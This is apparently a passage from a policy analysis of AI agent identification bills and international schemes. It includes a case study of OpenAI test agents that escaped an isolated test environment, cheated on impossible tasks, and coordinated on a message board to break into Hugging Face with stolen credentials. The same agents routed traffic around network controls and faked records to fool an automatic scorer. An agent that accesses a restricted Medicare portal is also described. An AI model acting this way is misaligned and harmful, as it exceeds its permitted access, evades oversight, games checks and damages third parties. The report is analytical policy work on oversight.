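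The bill also wouldn't settle who pays when an agent overspends. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs far more than expected. The bill doesn't say whether the agent's booking legally binds the user, or how the user, seller, platform and provider should share the loss.

### Reception of the AI AGENT Act

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, gives the most detailed criticism of the bill in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). She supports the aim of giving people agents that can stand up to large platforms, but argues that the technology to enforce the bill doesn't exist yet.

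A log could show that an agent secretly favoured a platform only if it reliably recorded the agent's reasons as well as its actions, and current models' written reasoning isn't dependable enough for that. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to the agent responsible.

Loyalty is also hard to define. Shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and an agent may have to guess how much each matters to them. If Maria's assistant picks a more expensive hotel that pays the travel company a commission, it may have favoured the company or predicted that she would like the hotel. Goodman expects it to be hard to tell which happened in such cases. She doesn't think this makes the bill pointless, because the government could push companies to develop better auditing.

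These problems affect the duties more than the register, because the FTC can record a provider's name and address without understanding how its agents reason. Goodman's political objection, however, applies to registration in particular. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Goodman warns that the FTC may no longer have the independence that registration requires. A government could, for example, threaten to deregister a company for political reasons.

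Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether requiring platforms to admit outside agents would give attackers more ways in, and expects the rules to strain businesses that rely on targeted advertising.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want organisations to know which agents are running on their networks. Staff may start agents without telling anyone, and agents may come built into other companies' software. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the two congressmen were introducing their bill on 3 September, but *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, gives the date as 9 September.

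NIST would have a year to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. An organisation following them would keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems and verify who built and operates each one, using more than "just a vendor's word". It would also monitor the agents, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and be able to cancel an agent's access at any time.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when buying and using agents. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would help apply them across the civilian government. As with other NIST standards, courts and insurers might come to expect other organisations to follow them too.

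The inventory would stay with the organisation. If `booker-5:k7` got into the hotel's internal network, the hotel could use the standards to detect it and find out who runs it. The standards would help less with a booking made through the public website, unless agents generally carried credentials the hotel could check.

The bill's supporters include two groups concerned with AI policy and the companies Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox praises the bill for building on the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. GoDaddy, whose proposed Agent Name Service also relies on web addresses, could benefit if NIST chose this kind of design.

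### Bans on bots that hide their identity

News publishers have been the main supporters of a different approach, which is to make it illegal for a bot to hide. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with one cosponsor from each party. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, said its members were "drowning in bot traffic".

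The 17 July draft defines a bot as any software that accesses a website, and mentions AI agents explicitly. A "stealth bot" is one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, in particular through an accurate User-Agent header. The bill would prohibit using a stealth bot in a way that is likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human for use with generative AI. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and states could sue on behalf of their residents.

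One undisclosed booking by Maria's agent probably wouldn't burden the hotel, but forty bookings and forty cancellations might. The second prohibition could cover an agent that poses as a person, even if it does no damage. It is less clear whether the prohibition would cover an agent that calls itself Chrome only so that pages display properly, because its developer may not intend to deceive anyone.

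The bill would make it illegal to put a false name in the header, but it doesn't require a signature, so false names would be no easier to detect. Even a truthful header would usually identify only the company behind the software, not Maria or her particular instance.

New York's bill is narrower, protecting only news sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state, though the sources may be based anywhere, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*. A bot must name its software, version and company and disclose every possible use of the content. Martinez and colleagues doubt that all this would fit in the header. An operator breaks the law if its undisclosed bot burdens or economically harms the news source, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

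The bill would also let publishers subpoena internet providers and other services to identify a suspected violator without first filing a lawsuit. None of the federal bills gives victims a comparable way to find out who is behind a bot. The subpoena power would help most against operators who don't intend to identify themselves, which is also where voluntary IDs are weakest.

This power is also one of the main reasons people oppose the bill. The digital rights group EFF and 17 other organisations asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, objecting that publishers could unmask someone without showing any misconduct or injury. Martinez and colleagues see some judicial oversight in the subpoena process, but no apparent limit on how a publisher may use the name afterwards.

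EFF argues that anonymous bots can serve the public. Reporters at The Markup used crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to investigate whether Amazon favoured its own brands. Amazon could have shown different results to a crawler that announced its purpose. EFF also points out that naming a crawler doesn't reduce the load it puts on a server, and would prefer technical measures against excessive crawling. That objection is stronger for crawlers that only read pages than for agents that make bookings or payments, because a business has more need to find someone after a transaction.

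### Frontier AI bills and the intelligence agencies

Other bills on the most advanced, or "frontier", models deal mainly with testing the models and shutting them down. The measures their sponsors emphasise have little to do with agent identity.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. According to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The companies would have to be able to stop a model, suspend risky accounts and cut off users. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company would need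 good internal records to suspend the right account, but these duties don't involve an identifier visible to businesses that deal with an agent, such as a hotel.

Sen. Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, a bill on frontier models, on the same day as the AI AGENT Act. According to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the bill would require testing of the most advanced models before deployment and set up voluntary incident reporting like that in aviation. Warner thus keeps agent registration, a consumer measure, separate from the control of dangerous models.

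Binding rules of either kind have been hard to pass in Congress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. US officials also urged other G20 countries in September to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, according to Axios.

In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa called for agents to have digital IDs, which PYMNTS likened to birth certificates. The comparison suggests that an agent would receive its ID when it is created, as Blycha and colleagues propose. But Cossa was discussing the government's difficulty in recognising agents across its own agencies, and a system for that purpose needn't be open to outsiders such as a hotel or its lawyers.

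### The European Union, Singapore and China

The EU's AI Act doesn't require AI agents in general to have an identifier or be registered, and its database covers only certain high-risk systems. The act does require AI systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule serves only the simplest aim of an agent ID, which is to show that an agent is involved. If a customer's AI agent emailed a hotel, the receptionist should be able to tell that an AI wrote the message. But the rule doesn't entitle the receptionist to know whose agent it was, and it doesn't cover a booking form that only the hotel's server reads.

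In January 2026 Singapore's regulator IMDA published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent that answers for it, and that users not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that identity systems don't yet handle agents well. Like NIST, it focuses mainly on how organisations manage their own agents, and there is no public register.

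China has gone further toward a national system, with identity standards and a call for a central registration platform. But its planned scheme for linking agents to verified owners is voluntary, so it would not create a general duty to register.

### How far lawmakers drew on the research

The Chinese scheme has the clearest connection to research on agent IDs, because He and colleagues helped build the system they describe in their paper.

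In the United States, the similarities to research on agent IDs seem to come mostly from other sources. Warner's announcements cite none of that research. They trace the AI AGENT Act to the ACCESS Act, which Warner first introduced in 2019 to let people appoint a trusted service to manage their social media accounts. Goodman connects the bill's duties of loyalty to an older proposal by Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain that online platforms should act as "information fiduciaries" for their users. The bill resembles that proposal much more closely than it does Zittrain's later proposal to label agents.

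Gottheimer's announcement cites security incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, and the demand for disclosure by bots came largely from publishers. Staff in any of these offices may have read the research without citing it, but each bill can be explained by a problem its supporters already had. That may be why the bills would identify agents to users, platforms, network owners and publishers, but seldom to anyone else an agent might harm.

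## Whether identification helps against catastrophic risks or only ordinary misuse

Supporters of agent IDs worry about problems such as forty cancelled hotel rooms, but also about much greater dangers. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues fear that agents as capable as human scientists could help groups develop biological or chemical weapons that they lack the expertise to make themselves. Hadfield and colleagues fear attacks by agents that have no human principal. It isn't obvious that an ID designed to trace a bad booking would help with either danger.

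A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The most dangerous people and agents won't identify themselves. Someone planning a mass killing will steal an ID or run an agent without one, and an agent that has escaped its operator's control has no reason to carry one.
2. Investigators find out who was responsible only after the harm. This is good enough for a lost deposit, which somebody can repay, but nobody can undo an epidemic.
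3. The prospect of being caught deters only those with something to lose. An agent without assets can't pay a fine, and some people are ready to die or go to prison.
4. Identification therefore helps with ordinary misuse and does little to prevent catastrophes.

Supporters of IDs concede much of this. Chan and colleagues accept that malicious users can run their own agents to avoid detection. Arbel and colleagues want to sanction agents through companies that own property because a penalty requires assets that can be seized.

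Identification may still help against catastrophic risks in several ways. If a dangerous agent shows no ID, a bank, cloud provider or laboratory supplier can refuse to serve it. Some harms build up over days, so a victim who can quickly reach the operator may be able to stop them partway. Records that link agents to each other may expose a coordinated group before it finishes its work. An agent may have no money to pay damages, but the company running it usually does, and that company decides how carefully to contain the agent. If investigators can trace small incidents, they may also get warning of larger ones.

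The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides evidence on some of these points. But Hugging Face had no agent ID to use, so any account of what an ID would have changed is still inference.

### How investigators traced the Hugging Face attack

The attack began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and believed the agents could not reach the internet. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in.

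OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent was working on its own task, not as a sub-agent of a single main agent, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

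The researchers didn't examine how the attack was traced, so the account of that comes from the two companies.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that AI agents attacked it, but doesn't know which model they used |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | OpenAI's security software raises an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network |
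| 20 | The companies compare their findings and connect the agents to the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without identifying who was behind it. The company had logged more than 17,000 events, worked out what the attackers did and reported them to law enforcement. But it couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or on a downloaded model.

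The connection came from matching details, according to OpenAI's technical report. While investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew the attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

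Tracing the attack took nine days from the start of the break-in, or a week from its end. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

A more careful attacker would probably have been harder to find. OpenAI's agents had left behind the name of one of the company's servers, and they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry. OpenAI also cooperated once it found the stolen credentials, whereas a criminal gang would have had good reason to keep quiet.

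### What an ID would have changed

An ID probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents got in partly by using real users' credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. Even if Hugging Face had required IDs from agents, these agents could have posed as those users.

The ID might not have reached Hugging Face either. OpenAI could have had its network attach one to everything the agents sent, but the agents had found a way around the network's controls and relayed some of their traffic through other companies' services. Letting the agents attach their own IDs would have been riskier still, because an agent might falsify its ID. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had faked part of the record of what they did, though the fakes were small and meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, not law enforcement.

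If a genuine ID had reached Hugging Face, the largest benefit would have been faster attribution. Hugging Face already knew how to reach OpenAI, and the two companies were in contact by 17 July, but they took another three days to discover that they were investigating the same agents. They lacked a reason to compare records, which an ID in Hugging Face's log would have given them.

Faster attribution wouldn't have shortened the attack on Hugging Face, which had stopped the agents on its own, but it might have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to break further into OpenAI's network. If OpenAI had learned of the attack on 13 July, it could have stopped the tests six days earlier.

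But OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the internal service that hosted the messages. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

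Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI knew which test was causing trouble but did not shut it down. OpenAI now concedes that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. This is the clearest evidence from the breach against relying on identification, because finding the responsible party helps only if that party recognises the danger and acts.

OpenAI has more confidence in monitoring. It estimates that its current system, which checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system doesn't need an ID that outsiders can see.

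Identifiers could still be useful inside the company. Links to ancestors wouldn't have exposed this group, since the agents weren't descended from one another. Using identifiers to monitor which agents were in contact might have worked better, because more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. But in May and June, many of OpenAI's agents shared one login to the service they used for messages, which would have made them harder to tell apart.

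The agents also gave themselves names, which confused even the investigators. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of the names of two agents. One had started the board, and the other sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

A complete list of running agents would have helped with the shutdown too. OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July to begin shutting down the tests. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Axios presents as a response to incidents like this one, would have organisations keep such a list.

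### The Medicare breach and the duty to tell victims

On 18 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs entered a restricted part of an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the notification took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

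*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it saw patients' records. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that OpenAI described access to aggregate statistics and internal file names, but Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that allegation in late September.

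An ID is most useful to a victim that has noticed something wrong and wants to find the culprit. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion has no reason to look up an ID, however good the register. Services Australia heard about the breach from the culprit's own company. The website also gives public statistics to anonymous visitors, so it had little reason to ask them for an ID.

An ID in the website's log might have helped afterwards, by showing which requests came from the agent and perhaps settling whether it wrote any files. But it wouldn't have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. A legal deadline for telling victims might have, especially if companies also had to search their agents' logs for outsiders the agents had affected, since victims also go uninformed when a company is slow to discover a breach.

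OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, whereas the Australian government had made no such announcement. The public can also learn of a breach late even after the company has notified the victim. The government disclosed the breach two weeks after OpenAI's notice, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

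### Refusing money, computing power and materials

The sceptic's objection that attribution comes too late doesn't apply when a business refuses to serve an agent at all. Services would enforce identification, as they would for ordinary misuse, but with a dangerous agent, refusing service matters more than the chance of tracing it later.

Hadfield and colleagues focus on the risk that criminals will tell agents to gain as much financial power as possible, which the agents could do too fast for regulators to keep up. Rogue agents might eventually do the same without being told to. New payment protocols make agents' transactions easier to follow, but mostly don't stop an agent from accumulating wealth.

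In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues proposed limiting agents' access to payment systems. An agent might have to pass compliance checks before making any payment, and might be barred from some kinds of transaction. Banks would also need agreed procedures for freezing accounts known to be linked to rogue agents. These measures depend on knowing which accounts agents use, which is hard if an agent logs in as its user.

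If the limits are too strict, agents may turn to cryptocurrency instead. Hadfield and colleagues fear that a rogue agent could then earn money in the informal economy and keep it in hidden wallets, which would be harder to monitor than a bank account. Requiring many more businesses to verify their customers' identities could help, but Hadfield and colleagues consider this onerous and hard to apply evenly.

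One proposal is to start by training agents not to use cryptocurrency without a human's permission. This would be less effective against the agents that prompted the concern, because criminals can give their agents permission and rogue agents may ignore their training.

A company that rents out AI chips or sells biological materials can ask for an ID even if the customer pays in cryptocurrency. For catastrophic risks, checking what an agent buys may therefore matter more than checking how it pays.

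The Hugging Face attack exposes a weakness in all these proposals, because an agent may not need to buy anything from a seller who could refuse it. Without trying to buy anything, OpenAI's agents ran code in another customer's space on a cloud service and stored files in a stranger's account. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had used in the incident.

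Stolen computing power may be hard to keep, since the owner can notice and take it back. The attack lasted only days, so it doesn't show whether an agent could keep running on stolen machines for months. Dangerous materials are harder to steal over the internet, so refusing to supply them is more promising. But this is also an inference, since nobody has shown that ID checks can keep a determined agent from getting what it needs.

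### Small incidents as warnings

METR wants AI companies to log cases of agent misbehavior and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. It has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Events in the months before the July attack support the idea that small incidents can come before large ones. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials to create projects on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but both involved Hugging Face and similar behaviour. If the agents had carried IDs in May, Hugging Face might have noticed them and complained to OpenAI then. A complaint from another company might have been harder to dismiss than an internal alert.

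An early complaint might also have made no difference, since OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs and traced some of them correctly, yet the tests continued. One attack isn't enough to tell how often an early complaint would prevent a later disaster.

Reports of small incidents would also have to name the model. Otherwise several companies might each take the same fault for an isolated accident.

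### What an ID adds in five cases

Of the five cases below, only the one about internal agents is based directly on the Hugging Face attack. The other four are judgments about what would probably happen if the ID were genuine and services checked it.

| Case | Prevention | Detection | Attribution | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a commercial agent | Some, because the fraudster fears being caught | Some, by connecting victims' complaints | Much, unless the fraudster signed up under a false name | Much, because the deployer can suspend the account |
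| An honest user's agent malfunctions | Little | Much, if several services report the same agent | Much | Much |
| A company's internal agents break out of a test | Little | Some, inside the company | Much, if the ID survives the escape | Some, if the company acts on a report |
| A self-hosted agent has no human principal | Some, if sellers refuse agents without IDs | Little while many honest agents have no ID | Little | Little, except by cutting off purchases |
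| A person seeks biological weapons | Some, if suppliers also check human customers | Little | Some, but possibly after an attack | Little |

The sceptic's argument is weakest for fraud, because a fraudster needs a commercial service and wants to keep the money and avoid prison. IDs should help here, though the police could also trace the money.

Malfunctioning agents can also cause very large accidents. Chan and colleagues note that one agent moving money quickly may do no harm, while vast numbers doing the same thing could crash a stock market. The sceptic's objection that dangerous agents won't identify themselves wouldn't apply here, because the agents' owners wouldn't be hiding. Regulators could use IDs to find out which deployers to call. The 2010 flash crash is evidence that automated trading can cause this kind of trouble, but it doesn't show that IDs would stop it in time.

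Internal agents fall in between. The company running them has money, a reputation and a known address, so the prospect of being identified gives it a reason to contain them properly. That prospect may not deter the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

Scepticism about identification is better justified when an agent has no human principal, because there is nobody to sue and no operator to contact. Investigators might identify the model and warn its developer, but if the agent runs on its own copy of the model, the developer can't switch it off. Somebody has to find the computer or persuade the company that hosts it to act. A missing ID would help flag a suspicious agent only if most honest agents had one, and at the end of 2025 hardly any prominent agents signed their requests.

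Agent IDs add the least protection against biological weapons. Someone who wants a dangerous material can have an agent design the work and then order the material themselves. The supplier would see an ordinary human customer, so a rule for agents only would miss the order. If the supplier checks every customer, that check provides most of the protection, and the agent's ID adds little more than a record of which agent helped.

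The agent may also do its most dangerous work before anyone places an order, by explaining a method or correcting a mistake. No outside business takes part in that conversation, so nobody would ask for an ID. A commercial deployer could notice the questions and refuse to answer them, but a model running on the person's own computer has no deployer to do so. Tracing an attack might help the police prevent another one, but it would not help the first victims.
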